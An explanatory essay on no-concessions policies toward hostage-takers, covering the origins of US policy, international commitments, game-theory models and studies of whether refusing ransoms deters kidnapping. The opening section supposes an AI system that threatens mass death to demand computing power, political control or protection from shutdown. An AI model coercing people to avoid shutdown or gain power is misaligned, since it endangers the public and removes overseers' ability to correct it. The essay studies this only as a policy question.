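# No-concessions policies and public resolve under threats of mass harm

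## What is a no-concessions policy, and what is it meant to resist?

A no-concessions policy is a standing public commitment, usually by a government, to refuse anything of value to those who take hostages or threaten to kill people. The United States has had one since the 1970s, and the United Kingdom has a similar rule. Both governments had in mind kidnappers and hijackers, who could kill a few hostages or a planeload of people. It is now conceivable that an AI system could show that it can kill far more people, then make demands such as more computing power, a guarantee that nobody will shut it down, or a share of political control. This raises the questions of whether governments would comply and whether their citizens would want them to.

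No AI system is known to have made such a threat, so the evidence comes from analogies that each fit only part of the case. A kidnapper makes a clear demand but endangers few people. A bomber fleet endangers whole cities, but usually during a war that has already begun. Survey respondents can consider the exact question, but they are in no danger when they answer it.

Scholars of coercion distinguish deterrence from compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done, as when a nuclear-armed state warns that it will answer an attack in kind. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop something they are already doing, as when a kidnapper says that a hostage will die unless a government releases prisoners. An AI that used threats to demand computing power would be engaged in compellence. If it warned that people would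 die if engineers tried to switch it off, that would be deterrence. Yielding would then be much harder to see, because the engineers would only have to leave the machine running.

Coercion by punishment works by hurting civilians, or threatening to, until resistance no longer seems worth the harm. For example, an air force may bomb housing so that the residents will press for peace. Coercion by denial works by convincing the target that its resistance cannot succeed, as when an army cuts the last supply road into a besieged town. A concession is anything of value that the target gives because of the threat, whether money, prisoners, a policy change, territory or control. A government makes a concession when it frees fifteen prisoners to get an ambassador back.

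Whether giving in is worthwhile depends partly on assurance, the threatener's promise not to do the harm if the target complies. A kidnapper offers assurance when he promises to free the hostage once the ransom arrives, and a family that doesn't believe him has less reason to pay. Resolve is the willingness to keep refusing as the consequences of refusing get worse. A cabinet that still rejects a demand with a hundred lives at stake has more resolve than one that gives in at ten.

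### How the American policy arose

The United States had no settled rule when guerrillas kidnapped Charles Burke Elbrick, its ambassador to Brazil, in September 1969. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, RAND Corporation terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins (2018) recounts the American position that the host country had to protect foreign diplomats and do whatever would get them back. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for Elbrick. Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico later made similar releases, with tacit American approval.

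Uruguay broke the pattern in 1970. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The Uruguayan government, which feared a coup by its own hardliners, resisted. American diplomats urged it to negotiate and even considered a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information, but the guerrillas killed Mitrione after ten days. A year later, kidnappers in Turkey seized four American airmen and demanded $400,000. This time US officials told the Turks that Washington would neither pay nor make Turkey pay. Jenkins attributes this harder line to the growing number of kidnappings and hijackings; nobody had reviewed the alternatives. In these years the United States mainly wanted to stop host governments from handing the problem to Washington. Discouraging future kidnappers became the main justification only later.

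The hostage-taking that settled the policy began in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, on 1 March 1973. Eight gunmen from Black September, a Palestinian militant group, seized the Saudi embassy at the end of a reception for George Curtis Moore, the departing deputy head of the American embassy. They took Moore hostage along with the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, and Belgian, Jordanian and Saudi diplomats. They demanded the release of prisoners who were mostly Palestinian guerrillas but included Sirhan Sirhan, who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968.

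When a reporter asked about the Sirhan demand the next day, President Nixon refused to make a concession but left talks open. He said of giving in to blackmail that "we cannot do so and we will not do so" (Nixon, 1973, *The President's News Conference*). In the same reply, he said that William Macomber, a senior State Department official, was on his way "for discussions" and that the government would do everything it could to free the men short of giving in to blackmail.

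Retellings tend to lose that distinction. Briggs (2022), in *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’*, an explainer for the think tank Chatham House, says Nixon ruled out negotiation altogether in a seemingly improvised answer. He may have been more prepared. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists Khartoum among the subjects of the president's call that morning to his aide Patrick Buchanan to prepare for the news conference, although the entry does not indicate what wording they discussed.

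Broadcasters carried Nixon's remarks in the Middle East, and by Jenkins's account the gunmen heard them. Hours later they killed Noel, Moore and the Belgian chargé d'affaires. A US government study of the attack, *The Seizure of the Saudi Arabian Embassy in Khartoum*, gives a more complicated account of the killings than people who blame Nixon's refusal do. The gunmen extended their deadline three times. They killed the three men after concluding that they would not get the prisoners they wanted freed, and after reportedly receiving orders from Beirut, where Fatah, the Palestinian movement behind the operation, had its headquarters. According to the study, the planners had not expected to free their most important prisoner, and one of their main goals was to strike at the United States over its Middle East diplomacy.

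Robert Fritts, the diplomat who flew in to replace Moore, was just as doubtful that Nixon's words had brought on the murders. "I have no proof either way. Nobody does," he said in an oral history interview, ADST's *The Terrorist Attack on the Saudi Embassy Khartoum 1973* (2013). He guessed that Moore was doomed from the start, because Black September had let its hostages go in an earlier embassy seizure and needed to restore its reputation. Neither account completely rules out Nixon's statement as a cause, since a public refusal by the president could easily convince gunmen that their demands had failed. But it was probably one influence among several, and perhaps a small one.

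The political effect is easier to trace. No White House could have been seen to consider freeing the killer of a former president's brother, so refusal was almost forced in that case. After two diplomats died, refusal became the rule for every later case. Jenkins describes the rule as "sealed in blood." Briggs doubts that it works but agrees that later governments found it nearly impossible to abandon.

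### What governments have promised

The current American wording dates from June 2015, when President Obama replaced a 2002 directive after the Islamic State had murdered several American hostages. The White House's *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015), usually called PPD-30, says the government "will make no concessions to individuals or groups holding U.S. nationals hostage." It rules out "ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes, or other acts of concession," a list broad enough to cover an AI's likely demands.

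The policy "does not preclude engaging in communications with hostage-takers", and officials may speak to them directly, through intermediaries, or in support of a family's own efforts. It is therefore less strict than the popular version of the rule, that America does not negotiate with terrorists.

The policy has other limits. The directive does not apply once a foreign government confirms that it is holding an American; the State Department handles those cases separately. Captured soldiers have also been treated differently. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), a commentary by Jenkins, defends the exchange of five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl as an ordinary wartime swap, outside the policy on terrorist kidnapping. Jenkins adds that the policy discourages families and companies from paying ransoms abroad but does not prohibit it. The political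 scientist Danielle Gilbert gives a stricter account of the law in *‘No Concessions’?* (2019). She writes that American law forbids material support to designated foreign terrorist organisations, though prosecutors had never charged an American for paying a ransom, while payments to ordinary criminal gangs are legal and routine. She argues that, after all the exceptions, the policy amounts to a promise not to give government money to a designated terrorist group in return for a civilian.

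The international commitments rule out even less. At their 2013 summit at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland, the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial powers that then included Russia, said they "unequivocally reject the payment of ransoms to terrorists", arguing that ransoms pay for recruitment and attacks and give groups a motive to kidnap again. The passage, which the UK government published in *The threat posed by kidnapping for ransom by terrorists*, contains no pledge about prisoner releases or changes of policy.

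Seven months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2133* (2014) added political demands. Britain drafted it, and the British ambassador estimated that al-Qaeda affiliates and other Islamist extremist groups had collected at least $105 million in ransoms over three and a half years, according to UN News' *Security Council urges cooperation to tackle kidnapping for ransom by terrorists* (2014). The resolution's third paragraph "calls upon" all states to prevent terrorists from benefiting, directly or indirectly, from ransoms or "political concessions" and "to secure the safe release of hostages." It includes no guidance for a state that can do only one of these. "Calls upon" is also weaker than the language the Council repeats from its 2001 resolution on terrorist financing, under which states "shall" prevent and suppress the funding of terrorist acts.

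Recent American changes have added penalties without changing the core promise. The White House's executive order *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*, which President Trump signed on 5 September 2025, allows the secretary of state to name a country a State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention and respond with sanctions, passport restrictions or export curbs. It doesn't set a rule on concessions or mention PPD-30. Iran was the first country to be named, according to the White House's proclamation *U.S. Hostage and Wrongful Detainee Day, 2026* (2026), in which Trump also promised that the United States "will never yield to our enemies."

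In October 2026, Trump chose a new chief hostage diplomat, Reuters reported in *Trump picks John Coale as special presidential envoy for hostage affairs* (2026). Russia freed the American teacher Stephen Hubbard that month. Trump said he had waived some sanctions partly to protect the talks, ABC News reported in *Trump says US gave Russia nothing to free an American* (2026). PPD-30 did not govern the case, however, because a state was holding Hubbard. The directive appears to still be in force.

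None of these texts, read literally, would cover an AI that threatened a city. PPD-30 defines hostage-taking as abducting or holding a person to compel a third party, and an AI with a weapon need not hold anyone. The G8 and UN texts concern terrorists. The reasoning behind the texts might still apply to an AI.

### The reasons for refusing

Officials most often justify the policy as deterrence. If kidnappers never gain anything by seizing Americans, they should stop seizing them. For this to work, the kidnappers have to know about the policy, believe it, and want something it withholds. A group that takes hostages for publicity, or to kill them on camera, loses little when a government refuses to pay.

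A separate argument is that ransoms fund armed groups. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. The kidnappers of the journalist James Foley reportedly asked for $132 million. By Jenkins's calculation, that would buy several hundred thousand AK-47s at black-market prices, and it is more than 200 times what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda. The strength of this argument depends on the group's other sources of income. Briggs estimates that ransoms for European hostages made up only 3 to 5 per cent of the Islamic State's income in 2013 and 2014.

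Releasing prisoners undoes court decisions and may put dangerous people back on the street. Political concessions go further, because a government that changes its foreign policy to save a hostage lets the kidnapper make a decision that voters gave to someone else, and Jenkins asks who is then running the country.

Of the reasons for refusing concessions, only deterrence depends on how the threatener reacts. Refusing a kidnapper who has never heard of American policy, and would ignore it anyway, deters nothing, but it still denies him money, leaves court sentences in force and keeps policy with elected officials. The same would be true of refusing an AI that no announcement could influence. Giving it computing power would strengthen it, as cash strengthens a militia, and giving it a share of political control would directly take policy away from elected officials. But governments accepted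 these arguments when refusal endangered a handful of captives, and the arguments don't establish how many lives the integrity of a court or a budget is worth.

A no-concessions policy also affects how a government appears. In the early 1970s, Secretary of State William Rogers slammed his fist into his palm and told a private meeting that the country needed a "masculine policy" on terrorism. Jenkins, who tells the story, thinks looking firm has some value because a government that seems in control calms unreasoning fear. He also observes that toughness in negotiations appeals to American audiences.

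### Leaders and publics

As that appeal shows, a no-concessions policy is a promise made by leaders, and the people in danger may want something else. Their morale, meaning how they feel under attack, is also distinct from what they ask their government to do, since even terrified people can demand defiance.

Public pressure can also push governments towards concessions. Gilbert notes that crowds in France have marched to bring hostages home, and one former captive recalled that the size of the protests persuaded some of his kidnappers to hold out for more money. American leaders have usually expected more credit for firmness, but they too have had reason to fear blame for failing to free hostages. Many people believe that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he could neither rescue the Americans held at the embassy in Tehran nor negotiate their release.

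## Why promise to refuse, and why is the promise hard to keep?

A government that refuses a kidnapper accepts a loss now, possibly the hostage's death within hours, in the hope of preventing later kidnappings. Even if the refusal works, nobody can name the people it spared. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used simple game theory to ask when a government would still want to commit itself in advance to refusing. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

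### The hostage game

In the game described in *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), the government moves first by deciding how much to spend on guards, barriers and other protection. Economists call this spending deterrence, although it works by making a hostage seizure more likely to fail rather than by threatening anyone. The attackers then estimate their chances of capturing hostages and of winning a concession afterwards, and they attack if they expect to gain more than they lose. If they capture anyone, the government either concedes or refuses.

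Sandler and Arce describe the attackers' choice in words. As an inequality, it comes to this: they attack if

(1 − θ)(−c) + θ[pm + (1 − p)n] > 0

Here θ is the chance that the seizure succeeds (Sandler and Arce use the same letter for the chance that it fails), and c is what the attackers lose if it fails. p is the chance they assign to a concession, and m is what they gain from one. n is what they get if they hold hostages and the government refuses. If they don't attempt a seizure, they get zero.

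Suppose a seizure succeeds four times in five. The other numbers are as follows for two groups, one that wants only a ransom and another that also wants publicity.

| How the game ends | Chance, if the group attacks | Payoff to the ransom-seeker | Payoff to the publicity-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 0 |
| The seizure fails | 0.2 | −10 | −10 |
| The seizure succeeds and the government concedes | 0.8 × p | 20 | 20 |
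| The seizure succeeds and the government refuses | 0.8 × (1 − p) | −5 | 5 |

For the ransom-seeker, the left side of the inequality is 20p − 6, so the group attacks only if it puts the chance of a concession, p, above 0.3. A no-concessions policy is meant to push p below 0.3. The policy doesn't have to be completely convincing, because a kidnapper who thinks the government will break its word one time in four still won't attack.

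The publicity-seeker's expected gain is 2 + 12p, which is positive even when p is zero. This group attacks even when it fully expects the government to refuse, because a hostage crisis that ends in refusal still advertises the cause or produces a martyr. Better security could deter the group when it expects a refusal, if guards cut the chance of a successful seizure below two in three. But if a failed raid also makes martyrs, so that c is no longer a cost, better security won't deter it either.

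### Why the government breaks its word

Once attackers hold a hostage, the government compares the harm it would suffer by refusing their demand with the harm it would suffer by conceding, which includes both the concession itself and the damage to its reputation. If the concession would do 10 units of harm and the damage to its reputation 30, conceding would do 40 in total. An ordinary hostage's death would do only 15, so the government would refuse. Kidnappers who can work this out have no reason to take a hostage.

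Now suppose the hostages are people whose death would be a loss of 60 to the government, perhaps a president's daughter or a classroom of children. Conceding is still a loss of 40, so a government with the same values now does better to concede. Sandler and Arce mention that Israel, despite its policy of refusing, was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen seized at Maalot in 1974.

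Economists call a policy time inconsistent when it is best to announce in advance but no longer best to follow once the crisis comes. A promise to refuse concessions protects everyone a kidnapper might take. Once people have been taken, the promise has already failed to protect them, and the only argument left for keeping it is the safety of future hostages. Leaders may therefore give in because their choice has changed, even if they are as resolute as before.

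Attackers can anticipate this and take it into account when deciding whether to kidnap. If one possible captive in ten is worth more than 40 to the government, and kidnappers seize people at random, then p is 0.1 and a ransom-seeker won't attempt a kidnapping. If he can pick out such a person, p is close to 1 and his expected gain rises to 14. So a promise to refuse may protect ordinary travellers fairly well but leave the most valuable targets exposed and in need of guards.

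### What a successful pledge takes for granted

According to Sandler and Arce, Lapan and Sandler found that a pledge reliably prevents hostage-taking only if several conditions are all met. The attackers must believe the pledge and gain nothing from a refusal. The government must know beforehand what it could lose by refusing, so that it won't regret the promise whoever is captured, and it must spend enough on security to make seizures fail. Sandler and Arce consider all of these conditions doubtful in practice. The security condition also makes the pledge partly redundant. In the example, if fewer than one seizure in three succeeded, the ransom-seeker would not attempt one even if he was certain the government would pay.

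A no-concessions policy assumes that kidnappers gain nothing when a government refuses. Among political kidnappers, this is probably the assumption that fails most often, because they can get publicity from almost any kidnapping. A government would regret its promise only if the captive were unusual, and kidnappers who doubt the promise mostly do so because they expect that regret. In a University of Texas at Dallas news release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler said that groups had continued to seize Americans and Britons for propaganda after both countries adopted no-concessions policies. The United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country.

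Sandler still supports the policy because he thinks the number would have been much higher if Washington had paid. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), the study described in the release, linked kidnappers' negotiating successes to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. The example shows how both his claims can be true. The publicity-seeker gains 2 from attacking a government that always refuses and 14 from attacking one that always pays, while some groups with higher costs would attack only the government that pays.

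Criminal gangs gain little from publicity, so a credible refusal should work better on them than on groups that seek it. But as Gilbert pointed out, American law lets families and companies pay ordinary criminals.

### Reputation

In the government's calculation, reputation accounts for 30 of the 40 points against paying. Without it, the government would pay even for the ordinary hostage, since freeing the hostage is worth 15 points and the payment counts for only 10 against. The 30 points could represent three further kidnappings, each ending in a payment of 10, by people who saw the government give in. The figure therefore depends on how many others are watching and whether they could also take hostages, and it would be zero for a government that expected never to face another kidnapper.

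Lapan and Sandler considered reputation over several rounds. In *Calculating Terror*, a thesis on hostage-taking, Laster (2013) interprets their results as suggesting that a record of never conceding might be worth building in repeated games, but says they did not analyse such games in detail.

*Terrorism*, a preliminary working paper by Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), starts with the threatener, who has a similar problem keeping their word. Suppose a group threatens to attack unless the government gives up territory, but attacking would also hurt the group. If the government refuses, the group gains nothing by attacking, so a government that knows this ignores the threat. Repeating the game a fixed number of times makes no difference, because the threat is empty in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

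Intimidation works only if the government suspects that the group might attack whatever the consequences for itself. Ghosh and his co-authors therefore assume that some terrorists are "fundamentalists", who keep attacking until the government gives up, and that some governments are "tough" and never concede. Neither side knows which type it faces, so an ordinary terrorist may attack once to pass for a fundamentalist, and an ordinary government may hold out to seem tough.

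In their model, a government that looks tougher is less likely to suffer a first attack. But once that attack has come, a normal government can expect the same outcome however tough it looked beforehand. This is because a tough reputation deters ordinary groups, so a group that attacks anyway is more likely to be fundamentalist and is therefore more frightening. If one group in five is fundamentalist and always attacks, and half of the ordinary groups also attack a soft-looking government, there is a one-in-three chance that an attacker is fundamentalist. If only a tenth of the ordinary groups dare to attack a tough-looking government, that chance rises to about 71 per cent.

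In the paper's view, terrorists are usually more likely than governments to be truly committed. In that case, the government's expected payoff once conflict starts is the same as if it suffered one attack and then gave in. This is an average, and a government in the model may hold out much longer. Still, the result suggests that a reputation for refusing is valuable mostly because it deters threats, and that a government already facing one can't count on it for much help.

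### Ways of making the promise stick

Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), list three ways to make a commitment credible: reduce one's own freedom of action, change the future payoffs, or manipulate the risk. The most obvious way to reduce freedom of action is a law against concessions. Sandler and Arce suggest that a government might need a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking its word. American policy has no safeguard that strong. A president can replace PPD-30, as Obama replaced the directive before it. Even a statute would not bind a legislature that could meet overnight to repeal it.

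Delegation means giving the decision to someone who can't or won't concede. A police negotiator with no authority to release prisoners can truthfully tell a kidnapper so. But the kidnapper knows somebody else has that authority, and can address his demands to that person. An elected leader who hands over a decision in quiet times can usually take it back in a crisis, and voters will hold the leader responsible for the deaths either way.

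A public promise makes conceding less attractive, because a leader who breaks it looks weak or dishonest. Suppose the embarrassment adds 70 to the government's loss from conceding. The government in the example would then refuse for any hostage worth less than 110, including the one worth 60, but it would still concede to prevent a loss of 200. A large enough threat outweighs any finite penalty. The penalty can also lead governments to concede in secret, since they avoid the embarrassment for as long as the deal stays hidden. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986 while its public policy was to refuse concessions.

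An unbreakable commitment would remove these problems but create a worse one, because it would hold even in cases where almost everyone would want an exception. *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* models governments facing groups that want political change and may turn violent. In this model, a strict refusal to negotiate never reduces the government's losses, and democratic governments that cannot negotiate are more likely to strike first. Such a conflict is longer and more political than a kidnapping, so the result doesn't refute the case for refusing ransoms, but it does show that whether refusal helps depends heavily on how the conflict is modeled.

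### Why concede if violence may rise afterwards?

*Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) offers an explanation other than short-sightedness for why governments make concessions that are sometimes followed by more violence. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980. Palestinian attacks killed more people in the four years after the 1993 Oslo agreement than in the 15 years before it. In Northern Ireland, the Omagh bombing came a few months after the Good Friday peace accords of 1998.

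In his model, a terrorist movement has a moderate and an extremist faction, and the extremists value defeating the government outright more than the moderates do. The government offers concessions, and each faction decides whether to accept, which means disarming and coming out of hiding. Those who accept then choose whether to help the government hunt the others, while the government chooses whether to keep its promises. The factions still fighting decide how much violence to use, and the government decides how much to spend on stopping them. This repeats until one side wins.

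Concessions can increase violence because only the moderates accept them. Suppose the extremists want ten attacks a year and the moderates want two. If the factions have equal influence, the movement carries out six. After the moderates leave, nobody holds the extremists back, so they carry out ten, unless the split has left them with too little money and equipment.

The government may accept this because the former fighters know where the others hide. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each year of crushing the movement without their help and a 25 per cent chance with it. Leaving aside the chance that the movement wins, the conflict would last 20 years on average without their help, with six attacks a year and 120 in total. With their help, it would last four years on average, with ten attacks a year and 40 in total. Bueno de Mesquita's real examples include the Italian authorities' use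 of former terrorists as informants and the Provisional IRA's part in the crackdown on the Real IRA after the Omagh bombing.

Information also gives former fighters a way to hold the government to its promises. A group that has disarmed otherwise has little means of punishing a government that breaks them. In the model, the former fighters can withhold their help if the government cheats, and the government can withdraw the concessions if they stop helping. The government's promises are therefore credible only while some extremists are still fighting, because after that it needs no help. As a result, the model has no outcome in which every faction makes peace.

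The death tolls fit this account, but they don't establish it. Bueno de Mesquita lists several rival explanations, including a culture of violence within ETA and the possibility that concessions signal weakness. If concessions signal weakness, they should also encourage outsiders to attack, whereas if they split a movement, the new violence should come from the faction that refused the deal. A 2012 review by the terrorism research centre START, *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (VEOs are violent extremist organisations), found the theories and evidence inconclusive overall. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation also fits a peace settlement better than a ransom. A kidnapper who takes the money and disappears gives the government no information, and a threatener without factions has no moderates to split off.

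### When the threat is mass death

A kidnapper threatens few enough lives that the harm, the concession and the lost reputation are roughly comparable. A threat to a city changes their sizes. It also makes doubts about the threatener more important, so the government's calculation needs two more numbers. Let q be the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and r the chance that it comes even if the government complies. With L for the harm, K for the cost of the concession and R for the lost reputation, the government does better to concede if

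(q − r)L > K + R

When assurance is poor, r is high. Laster's thesis builds on a model in Nax's *Modeling Hostage Taking* (2008). Her version divides hostage-takers into "kidnappers", who want a ransom, and "killers", who murder their captives even after the government has met their demands. For a killer, q and r are equal, so paying achieves nothing, however many lives are at stake.

For anyone else, L can grow without limit. If each life counts for 15, as in the earlier example, a city of 100,000 people counts for 1.5 million, while the concession and the reputation together count for 40. Conceding would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of the attack by only one in 10,000, because that reduction is worth 150.

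Another model in Sandler and Arce's paper supports the same conclusion. A government faces either moderates, who will settle for a small offer, or hardliners, who will fight unless they get everything, and it can't tell which. Suppose the hardliners demand 20 and the moderates 8, a deal with the hardliners is worth 14 to the government before it pays, and the government would lose 10 in a fight. It should make the small offer as long as the chance of facing hardliners is below 75 per cent. If it would lose 1,000 in a fight, that threshold falls to 1.2 per cent, so a government that saw even a 2 per cent chance of hardliners would meet their full demand. Moderates would know this and have good reason to pose as hardliners.

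A government that followed this arithmetic would pay anyone who could make a large enough threat sound faintly possible, so R can't stay at 30. If many others could make similar threats, every payment encourages more, each with its own demand and risk of mass death, and reputation becomes a much stronger reason to refuse. That reason mostly disappears if only one threatener has the weapon.

The harm done by the concession can grow as well. Releasing a prisoner does about the same harm whether the threat is to one person or to a city, so the case for yielding to a small demand becomes very strong as the threat grows. But a threatener could demand permanent control of a country. A country of 60 million people might have to hand over its government or lose a city of 100,000. Even if refusing makes the attack certain and complying prevents it, refusing does less harm overall if losing self-government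 harms each inhabitant more than one six-hundredth as much as dying would. If the threat is to all 60 million, refusing does less harm only if living under the threatener is worse than death. Handing over control also raises r, because the country then cannot hold its new ruler to the promise.

The prospect of repeated demands lowers the value of paying, even when the demand is small. A threatener who keeps the weapon can make another demand the next day, whereas a kidnapper who releases his hostage must first capture someone else. If there is a 90 per cent chance of a new demand after each payment, a government that always pays will pay ten times on average. Ghosh and his co-authors leave out repeated demands, since in their model a terrorist who wins the territory keeps it and the conflict ends.

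Such a payment buys time, which can be very valuable if the government uses it to find the weapon, evacuate the city or discover that the threat was a bluff. The time is worth much less if the threatener uses it, and the money, to build a second weapon.

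## Does refusing ransoms deter kidnappers?

In theory, a kidnapper who wants only money will leave a country's citizens alone once he is convinced that their government won't pay. Officials have often claimed that this happens. In 2012 David Cohen, then the US undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said at Chatham House that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom. The claim is hard to test, because nobody can count the kidnappings that a policy prevented. Researchers have instead compared countries and periods with different records of paying, and have reached conflicting conclusions.

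### RAND's early case studies

In 1972 the State Department asked RAND to help develop ways to negotiate for hostages. Jenkins and his team studied kidnappings in nine countries, most of them in Latin America. They found the evidence that a no-concessions policy deterred kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", in the words of the foreword to Jenkins's 2018 review. He recalls that this finding led to frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, but the policy did not change.

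Kidnappings continued both in Brazil, where the government made concessions, and in Uruguay and Argentina, where governments refused. In the 15 months after guerrillas in Brazil seized Ambassador Elbrick, they also took the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. The government freed 15 prisoners for Elbrick, 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss, which seemed to show that concessions invite more kidnapping. But kidnappers in Uruguay often wanted publicity and made no demands, so they could continue without concessions. In Argentina, guerrillas responded to the government's refusal by targeting companies, demanding tens of thousands of dollars at first and eventually tens of millions. A single kidnapping there could bring in $1 million, as much as Uruguay's Tupamaros got from about 30 bank robberies.

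By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, whatever their governments' policies on concessions. RAND's researchers thought the main reason was that the security forces had suppressed the guerrilla groups, often with mass arrests and torture. Ransom kidnapping also became rare in the United States, where families routinely paid. The FBI didn't interfere with the payments. It used the kidnappers' messages to learn about them, and eventually caught nearly all of them.

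Case studies like these can't isolate the effect of concessions. Brazil, for example, followed each release of prisoners with a crackdown, including a reported 8,000 arrests around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping. Jenkins now thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it, though he admits that this view isn't firmly supported. The two claims are closely related, because if conceding leads to more kidnappings than refusing would, then refusing prevents some, even in a country where the number never falls.

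### Counting hostages by nationality

Many Americans and Britons are kidnapped even though their governments refuse to pay ransoms. There should be relatively few if kidnappers avoided the citizens of countries that refuse. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in START's Global Terrorism Database, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The American total was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even with a year's data missing, before it fell to 48 in the 2000s. These changes mostly followed conflicts, from Lebanon to Colombia to Iraq. Jenkins saw no clear pattern, and about eight kidnappings of Americans a year are too few to reveal a modest effect.

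*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the think tank New America, covers a larger set of recent cases, with 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The researchers found no clear link between a government's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. Instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen seemed to matter much more.

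Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center reached a similar view in *Held Hostage* (2015), which Jenkins summarises. They saw no discernible increase in jihadist kidnappings of French citizens, although the media often accused France of paying ransoms. They thought many kidnappers take whoever they happen to come across.

These counts leave out how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach, which is a serious weakness. If there were three times as many Americans as French citizens in dangerous areas, 225 American hostages and 143 French ones would mean that an American was only about half as likely as a French citizen to be taken hostage. Jenkins accepts that Americans and Britons may top the list partly because so many of them are abroad. The counts therefore show that refusal does not keep Americans safe, but it could still have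 made them safer than they would have been without it.

### Estimating the effect of concessions

Brandt and colleagues looked for that smaller effect by following three groups of countries over time. The first was the United States and the United Kingdom, and the second was the European Union without the United Kingdom. The third, which they called the "Concessionaires", was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Several countries were in both the second and third groups.

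The groups' concession rates differed less than their reputations. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in about 11 per cent of American cases, 10 per cent of British cases and 24 per cent of Concessionaire cases. From 1978 to 2000, the American rate was 23 per cent, slightly higher than the Concessionaires' rate. Jenkins suggests that the earlier American figure may include concessions by other governments, as well as the secret American deals over hostages in Lebanon.

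The researchers' model starts from the fact that the number of kidnappings varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If a group of countries averages two kidnappings a month, and each happens independently of the others, a formula called the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any monthly total. The chance of none is about 14 per cent, and the chance of five or more is about 5 per cent. One month with five kidnappings is therefore only weak evidence of a change, but a year averaging five a month would be very strong evidence.

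A changepoint is a date when the underlying average shifts, for example from two kidnappings a month to four. A Bayesian changepoint model uses the monthly counts to calculate how probable each possible date is, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance. This lets them separate lasting shifts from ordinary bad months and study how kidnapping rates respond to terrorists' successes in negotiation.

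Kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to an estimated 26 to 57 per cent more kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, and 64 to 87 per cent more from 2001 to 2013. Concessions raised the typical monthly rate of kidnappings by 80 per cent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the Concessionaires after 2008.

The 87 per cent figure is the estimate for the American and British group, not a comparison of that group with countries that paid. It describes an increase that, in the researchers' view, the two countries avoided by mostly refusing to pay. The university's news release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, wrongly presents it as the difference between countries that negotiated and countries that didn't pay. In the release, Sandler puts the result more simply, saying that a government which gives in is "essentially trading one for one", because it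 gets one hostage back and kidnappers take roughly one more.

This is better evidence for deterrence than anything in the case studies, but the estimates could still be too high. An armed group that is gaining ground will probably capture more foreigners and win more ransoms, even if the ransoms have no effect on its plans. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active after 2001 in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Some of the increase in European kidnappings may therefore reflect where al-Qaeda was operating. The American and British estimate has a different problem, because it describes the effect of concessions that kidnappers of Americans and Britons rarely obtained.

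Analyzing one country at a time doesn't solve these problems. The economist Otto Reich of Massey University in New Zealand also studied negotiations with terrorists, and monthly data from individual countries were inconclusive.

Brandt and colleagues also found that casualties among terrorists generally did not curb kidnapping, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This can be reconciled with RAND's emphasis on suppression, because killing some of a group's members is different from destroying the group, and fundamentalists who accept death may be harder to frighten than the guerrillas of the 1970s.

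### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. New America counted individual hostages, including those taken by pirates, while Brandt and colleagues counted politically motivated kidnapping incidents. A mass kidnapping can greatly raise a count of individuals. In the West Point data, one incident in Niger accounted for 22 Italian hostages.

Secret payments affect every study. When the Tupamaros released the British ambassador to Uruguay in 1971, after eight months and without a prisoner release, people saw it as a victory for refusal. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had bought his freedom. Anyone compiling a database before then would have recorded the case as a refusal. If other kidnappers had heard about the money and been encouraged by it, their kidnappings would have appeared to follow a refusal. Such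 errors tend to hide any deterrent effect by making the results of paying and refusing look more alike than they are.

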